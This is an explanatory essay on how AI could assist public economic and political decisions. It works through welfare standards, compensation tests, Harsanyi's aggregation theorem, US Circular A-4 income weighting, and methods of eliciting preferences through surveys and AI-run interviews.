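# Using AI to make economic and political decisions that benefit everyone

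## The steps of a public decision and where AI can enter

A public decision, such as a tax, budget or law, binds many people, including those who would have chosen otherwise. Elected bodies and officials make these decisions, usually with advice from economists and lawyers. Some researchers now propose that artificial intelligence (AI) should help with this work or take over parts of it, from sorting citizens' letters to setting tax rates. These proposals raise the question of whether an AI could choose policies better than governments do.

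People disagree about what makes one policy better than another. The policy with the largest total gain may differ from the one with the best result for the worst-off, and both may differ from one to which nobody objects. Even after a standard is chosen, somebody has to find out what people want and what each policy would do to them. Knowing all of this would not give an AI system the right to impose its answer.

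People seem to separate whether AI could make better decisions from whether it should make them. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that gathers public views on AI, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries, and 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like their community to handle its decisions, only 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them and 8.4% chose a human deciding for them, while 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues and leaves the decision to them. The participants came from an online recruitment platform and two thirds were under 35, so the percentages are a poor guide to opinion in any one country. Still, the same people answered both questions, and roughly a third of them thought AI could decide better but did not choose to have it decide.

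### Preference, utility and rational choice

Theories of group decisions start from individual preferences. A preference compares two options, so a resident prefers a library to a swimming pool if she thinks the library is more desirable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out two standard conditions on a person's preferences. Completeness means that, of any two options, she likes one at least as much as the other. Transitivity means that if she likes the library at least as much as the pool, and the pool at least as much as a car park, she also likes the library at least as much as the car park.

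The usual defence of transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. Someone who would swap the car park for the pool, then the pool for the library, and then pay a little to swap the library for the car park would end up where she began, but with less money. Completeness is more doubtful. The encyclopedia's example is a choice between two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty, and a reasonable person may not need to have a view on it. But a government that funds schools and hospitals from one budget makes such comparisons even if it has no view.

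If a person's preferences over a finite list of options meet both conditions, an economist can represent them with numbers called utilities, giving a higher number to a more preferred option. The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* describes a utility as only marking an option's place in a ranking, not measuring pleasure or usefulness. Economists use "individual rationality" to mean choosing an option that ranks at least as high as every other option one believes to be available. This does not require selfishness, so a resident who ranks projects by what they do for her neighbours can be as rational as one who considers only her own tax bill.

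### When rational choices leave everyone worse off

Two households share a drain. Each can clear its own stretch, which takes 3 points of effort and gives each household 2 points of benefit. If both clear their stretches, each gets 4 points of benefit for 3 points of effort, a net gain of 1 point. The table shows all four outcomes, with the first household's result before the second's.

| | Second household clears | Second household does nothing |
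|---|---|---|
| First household clears | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| First household does nothing | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the second household clears its stretch, the first gets 1 by clearing and 2 by doing nothing. If the second does nothing, the first gets −1 by clearing and 0 by doing nothing. Doing nothing is better for the first household either way, and the second faces the same numbers, so both do nothing and get 0. Both would have preferred the outcome in which both clear and each gets 1.

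This is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied it at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story behind the name, in which a prosecutor tempts two prisoners to testify against each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives the general form as any game with T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for shirking alone, R for joint effort, P for joint shirking, and S for making the effort alone. Here the values are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The argument uses only the order of each household's own payoffs, so it doesn't require knowing whether a point matters more to one household than to the other.

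A cleverer adviser for each household, human or machine, would change nothing if it considered only its own client's points, because doing nothing is already the best reply to whatever the neighbour does. A rule that binds both households would help. If they agree that whoever leaves a stretch uncleared pays a fine of 2 points, doing nothing yields 0 if the neighbour clears and −2 if the neighbour does not, while clearing yields 1 and −1 respectively. Both households therefore clear, nobody pays the fine, and each gets 1 point. Compulsory taxes for drains, roads and courts rest on the same reasoning.

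People can also cooperate without rules if they meet repeatedly, because each can reward or punish what the other did last time. When Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row, the pair cooperated in some rounds. Neighbours can cooperate this way, but it is much harder to see how a million taxpayers who never meet could.

### One town, three projects

The drain is an easy case in that both households agree that clearing it is better than neglecting it, and they only need a way to get it done. Public decisions are more often like the following example. A town of 100 residents can carry out one of three projects. The residents fall into three groups, and the table shows how many points each person in a group would gain or lose compared with the fallback, which is what happens if the town makes no decision. In this example, the fallback is that nothing gets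 built.

| Group | Residents | Project X | Project Y | Project Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 35 | −2 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 25 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Residents in group A want project X, those in group B want Y, and those in group C want Z. Group B would rather have no project than X. No project is everyone's favourite, even though nobody is confused or irrational.

Unlike a ranking, the points in this table show how strongly a resident prefers one option to another. Decision theorists measure this strength by asking about lotteries, a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. A resident of group A should be indifferent between getting Y for certain and a gamble with a one-in-four chance of X and a three-in-four chance of nothing, since a quarter of 12 is 3. Utilities found in this way are called cardinal, and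 the sizes of the differences between them are meaningful.

However, they are meaningful only for one person at a time. If we multiply all of group B's numbers by ten, to −20, 60 and 30, they still describe exactly the same preferences, and the residents of B would make the same choices as before, even among gambles. But group B's combined loss from X grows from 70 points to 700, while group A's combined gain from X is still 480. So whether X does more good than harm to these two groups seems to depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that, without further assumptions, utilities give no basis for comparing one person with another.

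The town example stipulates the further assumptions that a point is the same amount of benefit whoever receives it and that points convert to money at the same rate for everyone. A payment worth 2 points would therefore leave a resident of group B exactly as well off under X as under the fallback. These assumptions make the arithmetic possible, but both are questionable. A given sum of money plausibly matters more to a poor resident than to a rich one, and no instrument can measure a person's points.

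### The steps in order

If the town council knew the table and everybody accepted one way of judging it, a pocket calculator could finish the job. Real councils have neither, and so the decision breaks up into steps:

1. The council chooses a standard of benefit: it settles what would make one project better than another.
2. It finds out what residents want. Nobody hands it the table; it has votes, surveys and complaints.
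3. It combines conflicting preferences into one choice, by majority vote or by some other rule.
4. It guards against dishonest reports. If the council simply adds up the gains that people claim, a resident of group B has a reason to claim 60 points for Y when the truth is 6.
5. It designs the policy itself. Few decisions arrive as three finished projects, and a tax schedule has to fix rates for many levels of income while people adjust their work and spending to it.
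6. It checks how much it can know about the effects, some of which depend on facts that only the residents have.
7. It seeks agreement, above all with those who stand to lose or who could block the project.
8. Somebody with the final say, the authority to make a decision binding, approves it.

Politics seldom follows these steps in order. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) describes two alternatives to the view of policymaking as a sequence of stages. One is that officials are "muddling through" with limited time and knowledge, and the other is that coalitions with shared beliefs compete for influence. The paper itself treats policymaking as information processing by institutions with limited attention. Approval doesn't end a decision either. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), a study of an online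 platform for group deliberation, counts revision among the basic parts of any deliberative system, because people change their minds and the group's position should change with them. The list is best read as showing how later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, a council can run an excellent survey before settling what counts as a benefit, but it won't know what to do with the answers.

### Language models and reinforcement learning

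Two kinds of AI matter most for these steps. One is the language model, which developers train on very large quantities of text by having it repeatedly predict the next word or word fragment. They then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. To write a reply, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. As a result, the same question can get different answers on different days, and topics that are rare in the training text, such as the concerns of a small language community, tend to be rare in the output. Fourie and colleagues liken such a model to a calculator that returns a plausible continuation instead of a correct number. This is a useful warning, but it understates what the systems can do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), leading systems match or exceed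 experts on standardised tests in a range of professional and scientific subjects, but they still sometimes produce false information and fail at some basic tasks.

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. After the program acts, it receives a number, called the reward, which its developers define. It tries different actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward over the long run. For example, a program might set a tax rate in a simulated economy, receive a score for how the simulated people fared, and adjust the rate over many thousands of rounds. Developers also use reinforcement learning in the final stage of training language models, giving higher rewards for answers that human judges prefer.

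In a program that sets taxes, the reward that somebody writes is the standard of benefit from the first step. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, approach this through social choice theory, the study of how to combine conflicting preferences into a joint decision. They argue that people should decide collectively on the training objective, the choice of data, and whether to build the system at all. A few people currently make most of these choices. A council that buys a finished system to choose between X, Y and Z may therefore be adopting someone else's judgment of what the town should value.

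### Five roles for AI

An AI system can take part in a public decision in five ways, which differ mainly in what happens to its output:

- An informing system supplies material and leaves the judgement to people, as when a language model searches citizens' submissions and old parliamentary debates for passages that bear on a bill.
- A recommending system proposes a course of action or argues for one. For *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), researchers tested six language models as possible advisers by feeding them Romanian Senate bills and comparing the results with the official explanatory memoranda.
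- An AI mediator drafts statements or proposals that a whole group might accept; the Habermas Machine, which writes consensus statements from participants' opinions, is the best-known example.
- An AI delegate votes, bargains or speaks for one person. On Habermolt, an agent interviews its user and can then submit opinions and rank proposals while the user is away.
- A deciding system has the final say, as it would if it awarded public contracts with no official to approve them. Albania's virtual minister for procurement, Diella, sounds like a case of this, but El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Edi Rama as saying that the government is not delegating final decisions to it.

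The same language model could fill all five roles. *Agora* (2026), a paper on teaching people to find consensus, cites a list of eleven possible uses of AI in citizens' assemblies alone, from helping with the agenda to drafting consensus statements.

Mediators and delegates are easy to confuse because both work with people's opinions. Low and colleagues distinguish them by what people have to do. With a mediator, participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on, so their attention limits how many can take part. A delegate removes that limit, but a person may then have a position on record without knowing it. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) adds that earlier research mostly treated AI as an assistant to the group, and instead examines the strategic choices members face once AI represents them.

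An AI that only informs a decision can still influence it. In the town example, a summary that reports "large gains for many residents" from X but omits the 2 points that each member of group B would lose could settle the matter before anyone votes. An AI's recommendation can also become the decision in practice. Fourie and colleagues warn that officials who rely on language models for analysis may lose the skill to do it themselves. An official without that skill can hardly reject a recommendation on its merits. They propose that a named person answer for every decision to which a model contributed, and that institutions keep the capacity to do the work without a model.

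How large a role people will accept for AI depends on the decision. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 47.8% wanted an AI's help with decisions about spending local taxes and 28.0% wanted a human's. Americans were warier about decisions on individuals. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 34% would let AI assist with hiring without making the final call, and 26% would let it assist with parole. Opposition to AI making laws was firmer, with 65.8% of the Collective Intelligence Project's respondents saying that AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decides more accurately than humans.

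## Choosing what counts as a benefit to everyone

The town council first has to decide what makes one project better than another. Economists and philosophers have proposed many standards, and four come up often. In the formulas below, gᵢ is the number of points resident i gains over the fallback, so gᵢ is −2 for each member of group B under project X.

The most cautious standard goes back to the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. A project is a Pareto improvement if gᵢ ≥ 0 for every resident and gᵢ > 0 for at least one. Y and Z both qualify because all three groups gain from each. X doesn't, because group B loses. But the standard doesn't rank Y and Z against each other. Groups A and B do better under Y and group C does better under Z, so switching from one to the other always leaves someone worse off.

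To rank all three projects, the council needs a welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's gains and losses into one score. The table applies three such functions.

| Standard | Formula | X | Y | Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of gains | g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₀₀ | 485 | 355 | 285 | X |
| Worst-off person's gain | min(g₁, …, g₁₀₀) | −2 | 1 | 2 | Z |
| Product of gains | g₁ × g₂ × … × g₁₀₀ | excluded | 3⁴⁰ × 6³⁵ × 1²⁵ | 2⁴⁰ × 3³⁵ × 4²⁵ | Y |

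Adding up gains is the utilitarian rule, associated with Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill. A point counts the same whoever gets it, so group A's 480 points outweigh the 70 that group B loses. John Rawls made the worst-off rule prominent, although he meant it for the basic institutions of a society and not for single projects. Its weakness is that it ignores gains to anyone but the worst-off, so Z would still rank first even if Y gave each member of groups A and B a thousand points.

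The product rule comes from John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining. It measures gains proportionally, so doubling one resident's gain from 1 to 2 raises the score as much as doubling another's from 6 to 12. The rule applies only to options from which everyone gains, which excludes X. Multiplying the gains of all 100 residents gives Y a product about 337 times as large as Z's. If the council instead treated each group as a single party, Z would win with a score of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, against 3 × 6 × 1 = 18 for Y.

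### Compensating the losers

X produces the most points, but it isn't a Pareto improvement because group B loses. Group A can compensate group B with money. If each of the 40 members of group A pays the equivalent of 7 points, they raise 280, which is enough to give each of the 35 members of group B 8. The gains per person become 5 for A, 6 for B and 3 for C. With these payments, X is a Pareto improvement over both the fallback and Y, which offers 3, 6 and 1. Group C might still hold out for Z, which would give it 4. The groups would have to bargain over the amount, since any payment between 1.75 and 12 points from each member of A leaves both A and B no worse off than under the fallback.

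In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker requirement. A change passes their compensation test if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. X passes easily, because 1.75 points from each member of group A would cover group B's whole loss. The test appealed to economists because it seemed to let them recommend a policy on grounds of efficiency and leave politicians to decide who deserved what.

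But if nobody pays, each member of group B is still 2 points down, even though group A could have compensated them. In the town, where points convert to money at the same rate for everyone, a project passes the test whenever total gains exceed total losses. The test therefore approves the same projects a utilitarian would, but it doesn't rely on the utilitarian's reason, which is that a point matters equally whoever gets it. A defender of the test can reply that governments make thousands of decisions, and that the people who lose from one will gain from another. This is plausible if losses fall more or less at random, but less so if group B is poor, since poor people can offer less money for the things they want and may lose every time. *Efficiency vs Welfare in Benefit Cost Analysis*, an article about US guidance on public spending, similarly argues that tests based only on efficiency can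 fail to maximise welfare and can be highly inequitable.

Tibor Scitovszky found a logical flaw in the test in 1941. Imagine that Ann and Ben each prefer a loaf and a pint of milk to two loaves or two pints, and that they face two plans:

| | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 2 loaves | 1 pint |
| Plan 2 | 1 loaf | 2 pints |

Moving from plan 1 to plan 2 gives Ben an extra pint, which he could hand to Ann. She would then have a loaf and a pint, which she prefers to two loaves, and he would be no worse off than before, so the move passes the test. But moving back to plan 1 also passes. It gives Ann an extra loaf, which she could hand to Ben. He would then have a loaf and a pint, which he prefers to two pints, and she would be no worse off than under plan 2.

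Scitovszky proposed requiring that a change pass the test and that the reverse change fail it. In this example, that rule leaves the two plans unranked. The reversal cannot happen in the town, because a point of compensation there is worth the same to everyone. Real projects change prices and the goods available, which changes what the compensation is worth.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

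If the compensation test doesn't avoid value judgements, the council needs an argument for one welfare function over the others. John Harsanyi offered the best-known argument for the sum. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, began by conceding that the old idea of welfare as a sum of measurable, comparable utilities had not survived the criticism of Pareto's followers. Abram Bergson had suggested replacing it with a welfare function of whatever form one's values recommended. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem narrows that freedom a great deal. As Mongin (1994) states it, the theorem has three premises:

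1. Each individual's preferences among lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for rational choice, so each person i ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility function uᵢ.
2. The preferences of the social planner, the single decision-maker that sets policy, meet the same conditions. The planner therefore ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function u.
3. If every individual is indifferent between two options, the planner is indifferent too.

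It follows that u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b, a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant.

In the town, tossing a coin between X and Z gives a member of group A an expected gain of 7, a member of B 0.5 and a member of C 3.5, each halfway between that person's gains from the two projects. The second premise requires the planner's score for the coin toss to lie halfway between its scores for X and Z, and the third requires the score to depend only on the individuals' expected gains. Only weighted sums of those gains, plus a constant, satisfy both premises for all options and probabilities. The worst-off rule doesn't, because it scores X at −2 and Z at 2, so the coin toss should score 0, but the lowest expected gain from the toss is 0.5. Keeping the worst-off rule therefore means giving up the second premise or the third.

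The theorem does not determine how large the weights are. To exclude zero and negative weights, we must also assume that the planner prefers an option whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. Equal weights require a further assumption about how to compare people. Harsanyi had supplied one in a 1953 paper, in what Mongin describes as his version of the "veil of ignorance", in which an impartial observer chooses without knowing which member of society she will be. With an equal chance of being any of the town's 100 residents, she would expect 4.85 points from X, 3.55 from Y and 2.85 from Z, and would choose X. According to Mongin and Pivato (2018), economists took time to recognise that these two papers had given their field a new direction.

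Peter Diamond challenged the second premise in 1967. Consider a hospital with one kidney and two patients, Ann and Ben, who would benefit equally. A planner who adds up utilities with equal weights is indifferent between giving the kidney to Ann and giving it to Ben. Under the second premise, the planner must then also be indifferent between giving it to Ann outright and tossing a fair coin for it. But the coin toss seems fairer, because it gives Ben a chance. A defender of the theorem can answer that "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Ann gets the kidney by decree" and may have a different value. I think this answer works here, but it weakens the theorem, since one could explain away almost any violation by describing the outcomes in more detail.

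Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's uᵢ describe choices among lotteries, and that nothing in the premises makes them a measure of how well a person's life goes. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* reports that the philosopher John Broome calls a doubt of this kind "the standard objection" to Harsanyi's case for utilitarianism. For example, two people might dislike risk to the degree that the numbers describing their choices among lotteries are the square roots of their wellbeing. One policy gives them wellbeing of 100 and 0, and another gives them 36 each. Total wellbeing is 100 under the first policy and 72 under the second, so a utilitarian picks the first. The square roots add up to 10 under the first policy and 12 under the second, so Harsanyi's formula with equal weights ranks the second higher.

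Mongin argued in 1994 that Harsanyi's defenders could answer at least one of Sen's major objections. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) defend the connection to utilitarianism by adding the assumption that the utilitarian ranking of outcomes that are certain can be extended to lotteries in a way that meets the theorem's conditions. If so, the theorem's formula is a weighted variant of the utilitarian sum. But this assumption is substantial, and it fails in the square-root example, where no ranking of lotteries can meet the three premises and also match the utilitarian ranking of all outcomes that are certain.

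### Comparing one person's gain with another's

The town's sums assume that a point is worth the same to everyone. Without that assumption, the council could just as well multiply group B's numbers by ten. The sums would then be −145 for X, 2,245 for Y and 1,230 for Z, so Y would have the highest total. The worst-off rule depends on the same assumption. Multiplying group C's numbers by ten raises the lowest gain under Y from 1 to 3 and leaves the lowest under Z at 2, so the choice changes from Z to Y.

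No such rescaling changes the result under the Pareto standard, which depends only on who gains and who loses. It doesn't change which option has the higher product either. Multiplying group B's numbers by ten multiplies both Y's product and Z's by 10³⁵, so Y stays ahead. So neither standard requires comparing one resident's numbers with another's, but both depend heavily on the fallback.

One way to make utilities comparable is to give everyone the same range, with 0 for their least preferred option and 1 for their most preferred. In the town, with the fallback included as an option, X then scores 58.75, Z 53.54 and Y 51.25, so X still wins, but Z has overtaken Y. This method treats all residents as having the same amount at stake, which is wrong if the project is a convenience for some and a matter of survival for others. Harsanyi thought that comparisons of utility between people had a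 factual basis, and Mongin counts Harsanyi's direct argument for this among Harsanyi's three main arguments for utilitarianism. People seem to make these comparisons all the time, for instance when a nurse decides which patient's pain to treat first.

The comparisons may not have to be precise. X has the largest sum if a point for group B counts for less than about 1.46 times as much as a point for anyone else, and Y does if it counts for more. So a council only has to agree on whether the ratio is above or below 1.46.

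### When unanimity should not decide

In 1970 Sen gave a reason to reject the Pareto standard, in an argument now known as the liberal paradox. The standard looks hard to reject because if everyone prefers one option to another, it is hard to see on whose behalf a planner could refuse it. In Sen's example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and either a prude reads it, a libertine reads it, or nobody does. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it to the libertine. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

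Suppose each man has the final say over whether he reads the book. The prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so nobody reading it ranks above the prude reading it. The libertine would rather read it than have nobody read it, so the libertine reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the libertine reading it, which makes the ranking circular. Majority voting can also produce circular rankings, but here the cause is a combination of two principles that most people accept: personal liberty in private matters and respect for unanimous preferences.

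Robert Nozick replied that rights should restrict which options the planner can rank, instead of being part of the ranking. Allan Gibbard pointed out that people can give up their rights by agreement, so the two men could sign a contract under which the prude reads the book and the libertine doesn't. Sen doubted that this would help, since enforcing such a contract would mean policing what the prude reads in private.

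I am persuaded by Sen's view that the unanimous preference carries little authority here because it consists of each man's interest in what the other reads. The same problem could arise in the town. A planner who has only the table of points cannot know whether some of group A's 12 points from X come from pleasure at group B's loss, or whether such pleasure should count.

### The fallback and the list of who counts

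Every gain in the town's table is relative to building nothing. If an earlier council has already signed a contract for X, the fallback is X. Y then gives the three groups −9, 8 and −2, and Z gives them −10, 5 and 1. X still has the highest total, because changing the fallback subtracts the same amount from every project's total. But the worst-off rule now selects X too, and the Pareto and product standards allow no alternative, because replacing X would make some residents worse off. An earlier contract for Y or Z would have protected that project in the same way. Standards that protect each person from loss therefore also protect whatever is already in place, even if it was a bad idea. The council could compare how well off people end up rather than how much they gain, which is closer to Rawls's idea, but it would then have to find out how well off everyone is to begin with.

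Governments have to make this choice in practice. *Circular No. A-4* (2023), guidance from the US president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on weighing the benefits and costs of regulations, tells federal agencies to measure against a no-action baseline, a forecast of the world without the regulation. This can differ from the world today. For example, the riverbank behind group B's houses may be eroding, so that each member will lose 3 points unless one of the three projects goes ahead. X would still leave them 2 points worse off than they are today, but 1 point better off than in the forecast. Measured against the forecast, X is therefore a Pareto improvement and also has the largest product. OMB warns agencies that if a regulation's preamble describes large effects and its analysis shows hardly any, the two may be using different baselines.

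The answer also depends on who is counted. If group C consists of the town's children and the council counts only voters, it would choose Y instead of Z under the worst-off rule, because the lowest gain among groups A and B is 3 under Y and 2 under Z. Or suppose 50 people who live downstream, outside the town, would each lose 3 points under X but nothing under Y or Z. Counting them lowers the sum for X from 485 to 335, below the 355 for Y.

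US policy on counting effects on foreigners has gone back and forth. Hay and Xie (2023) report that the 2003 version of Circular A-4 had agencies focus on benefits and costs to US citizens and residents and report effects beyond the border separately. The 2023 version kept that focus for many cases but listed situations in which the main analysis might include noncitizens abroad, such as when regulating on the basis of global effects could lead other countries to do the same. Greenhouse gases were the leading example. In its response to comments, OMB (2023) quotes critics who called predictions of foreign reciprocity "extremely speculative" and others who expected foreign governments to free-ride. OMB replied that agencies should examine the evidence case by case. Most of this argument is about whether helping foreigners benefits Americans, and evidence about reciprocity cannot settle whether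 foreigners count in their own right.

It is also hard to decide how much weight to give people who do not exist yet. In its 2023 circular, OMB told agencies to look far enough ahead to cover all the important effects, but analysts usually discount later effects, giving them less weight for each year of delay. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes that OMB raised the default rate from 1.7% in the draft to 2.0% in the final text. A benefit of 100 dollars a century from now is worth about 18.50 dollars today at 1.7%, and about 13.80 at 2.0%, so the increase cuts the weight given to people living then by about a quarter. Some policies also affect who will be born, and a person who would not otherwise exist has no fallback against which to measure a gain.

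### Income weights in US cost-benefit analysis

Circular A-4 is also a real case of a government choosing a welfare function. Traditional cost-benefit analysis adds up dollars. Economists often call these estimates unweighted, but OMB's 2023 text points out that they do use weights, namely weights under which a dollar has the same value for everyone. An extra dollar usually matters more to a person who has few, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. The 2023 version therefore allowed agencies to weight benefits and costs by income, with this formula:

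wᵢ = (yᵢ / y_med)^(−ε)

Here yᵢ is the median income of group i, y_med is the US median income, and ε measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. OMB considered 1.4 a reasonable estimate of ε. At that value, a dollar to a group with half the US median income counts as about $2.64, and a dollar to a group with twice the median counts as about $0.38.

For example, the entries in the town's table could be dollars instead of points, with group A having twice the median income, group B half the median and group C the median.

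| Net benefit | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every dollar counts the same | 485 | 355 | 285 |
| Weighted with ε = 1.4 | 72 | 625 | 407 |

X falls from first place to last because group B's $70 in losses now count for slightly more than group A's $480 in gains.

The weights were optional. An agency could present weighted figures as its main estimate only if they were at least as informative about welfare as the traditional ones, which it also had to show. OMB told agencies not to apply the weights to the value of reducing the risk of death. Agencies already used the same value for everyone, rich or poor, and OMB regarded this as income weighting long included in the traditional approach.

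The proposal drew 4,498 public comments, and an outside contractor selected nine peer reviewers. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues for weighting so that a recorded dollar represents the same amount of welfare whoever receives it. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* objects that the formula assumes social welfare is the sum of identical individual utility functions, and that applying it to property losses could be very inefficient. With OMB's numbers, protecting a 100,000-dollar house in the poorer group scores about 264,000, while protecting 500,000 dollars' worth of property in the richer group scores about 189,000. If their property were protected instead, the richer owners could pay the poorer one the full value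 of the house and still be much better off. This is the compensation test again, with the same weakness, because the regulation would not make them pay.

OMB withdrew the weights about fifteen months after issuing them. On 31 January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, published in the Federal Register as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which directed OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 version. The order is about reducing the cost of regulation and does not mention income weights. OMB made the change in a memorandum of 12 February 2025, and its list of memoranda as of July 2026 shows no later one on Circular A-4. In April 2025, OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) also restored the 1992 version of the companion guidance on federal programmes. The reversal followed a change of president, with little change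 in the evidence on how much a dollar matters to rich and poor people.

### What an AI can compute

An AI system can work out the result under each of these standards, even for decisions with far more than three options. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for an AI model whose decisions affect many people. The method describes each option by a list of features and each person's preferences by a list of weights on those features. The model's effects over all the decisions it is likely to face then reduce to a single list of numbers, called its impact. Multiplying each number by a person's weight for that feature and adding the results gives the model's effect on that person's welfare. The model's possible impacts form a convex, flat-sided shape, and computers can routinely find the point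 in it with the largest weighted sum of people's welfare. The same method can limit the harm to any person or group, or protect the worst-off person.

This improves on the usual way of training language models on human judgements, which pools everyone's answers anonymously. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite research showing that pooling can give minority groups less weight without anyone deciding to. Their method makes such decisions explicit, but somebody still has to choose the weight of each person's welfare, the limits on harm, and the fallback, which in their case is choosing at random between two options. They justify using weighted sums by citing Harsanyi's theorem, so the objections of Diamond and Sen apply here too.

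The choice of project can depend heavily on one input, such as a limit on harm. The town could choose the project with the largest total among those that give every resident at least f points. If f is −2 or lower, it would choose X. If f is above −2 but no higher than 1, it would choose Y. If f is above 1 but no higher than 2, it would choose Z, and above 2 no project qualifies. The choice can also depend on income weights. With the incomes assumed above, X has the largest weighted total only if ε is below about 0.3, and OMB's estimate was 1.4. The 2023 circular recommended looking for such "switch points", and an AI could find them for thousands of policies at once. That would help a council, which could leave the arithmetic to the AI and discuss whether anyone should have to lose 2 points.

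But this arithmetic can't determine the right value of f. A program searching for the best value would need a standard for judging the candidates, and that standard is what the council was trying to choose. Counting how many standards favour each project doesn't help either, because somebody has to decide which standards to count. In the town, the count would be a three-way tie, since the sum, the worst-off rule and the product each favour a different project.

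## Finding out what people want

All of these standards depend on the figures in the town's table, which a real council would have to find out. Before asking anyone, it has to decide what it is looking for, because "what people want" can mean three different things.

Suppose a government sets compulsory pension contributions. A 30-year-old cleaner says in a survey that she wants to pay in 4% of her wages, because she believes the state pension will cover her rent. This is her stated preference. Her informed preference is 8%, which she would choose if she knew that the state pension won't cover her rent. But what is good for her, judged over her whole life, might be 12%, because even with all the facts she gives little weight to years that are four decades away, and at 75 she would regret choosing 8%.

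The last figure is the most disputed. Setting 8% corrects her mistake about the state pension, whereas setting 12% overrules her. Some philosophers hold that what is good for a person is getting what she would want if she were informed, so they would choose 8%. Others think that a life can go badly even when the person was fully informed and chose it. Evidence about poverty in old age is relevant to this dispute but can't settle it. Surveys, records of behaviour, interviews and simulations mostly measure stated preferences, and at best approximate informed ones.

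### Surveys and records of behaviour

A pollster draws a random sample, asks everybody the same questions, and gives extra weight to groups that answered less often. With 1,000 people and evenly split opinion, the result falls within about 3 percentage points of the truth 95 times in 100, since 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) is about 0.031. Halving that margin takes four times as many people. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) write in *When Synthetic Users Fail* that running a survey takes months of work and costs thousands of dollars.

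The formula covers only random sampling error. It doesn't account for people who refuse to answer, leading questions, deliberate misreporting, or the many opinions that aren't settled. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave about a thousand people questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and repeated them two weeks later. Only 79.5% of the answers were the same.

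A survey can also collect too little information. If the council asks residents only for their favourite project, it doesn't learn that group B would rather have no project than X. To find that out, it would have to ask residents to rank all the options, including no project. It would have to ask about gambles to learn how strongly people feel, and many respondents find such questions confusing.

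Councils can instead infer preferences from what people do. If residents drive twenty minutes to swim in the next town, they presumably want a pool nearby. This method costs little when the records already exist, and a long drive is better evidence of interest than a survey answer. The typical error is to mistake a constraint for a preference. Residents may not travel by bus because no bus runs, and a poor family may stay away from a pool because of the entrance fee.

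A government that used chatbot conversations to gauge public opinion would hear from the few users who volunteer a view, and its results would shift with the news. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) used language models, checked against human judgements, to classify users' messages in 4.3 million conversations. Only 3.9% of the conversations touched on politics, and in most of those the user wanted information, a draft or help with a document, and expressed no opinion. After the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, American users voiced more opinions, and more extreme ones, while users elsewhere did not.

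### Interviews conducted by AI

An interviewer can ask for reasons and follow up on misunderstandings, so an interview can come closer to a person's informed preferences than a questionnaire can. Interviewing many people used to take large teams of trained staff. Park and colleagues built an AI system that interviews people aloud. It asks a fixed list of questions from an earlier study, the American Voices Project, starting with the person's life story and moving on to current issues. It also makes up follow-up questions based on what the person has just said.

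The system interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. Each participant received $60 for the interview and a round of surveys and experiments, or about $63,000 in total. In a pilot, the AI's transcripts were as useful for predicting people's survey answers as transcripts from trained human interviewers. Much shorter interviews might be nearly as good. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, a language model that read the rest still predicted 67.1% of the person's survey answers, compared with 69.4% from the full transcript.

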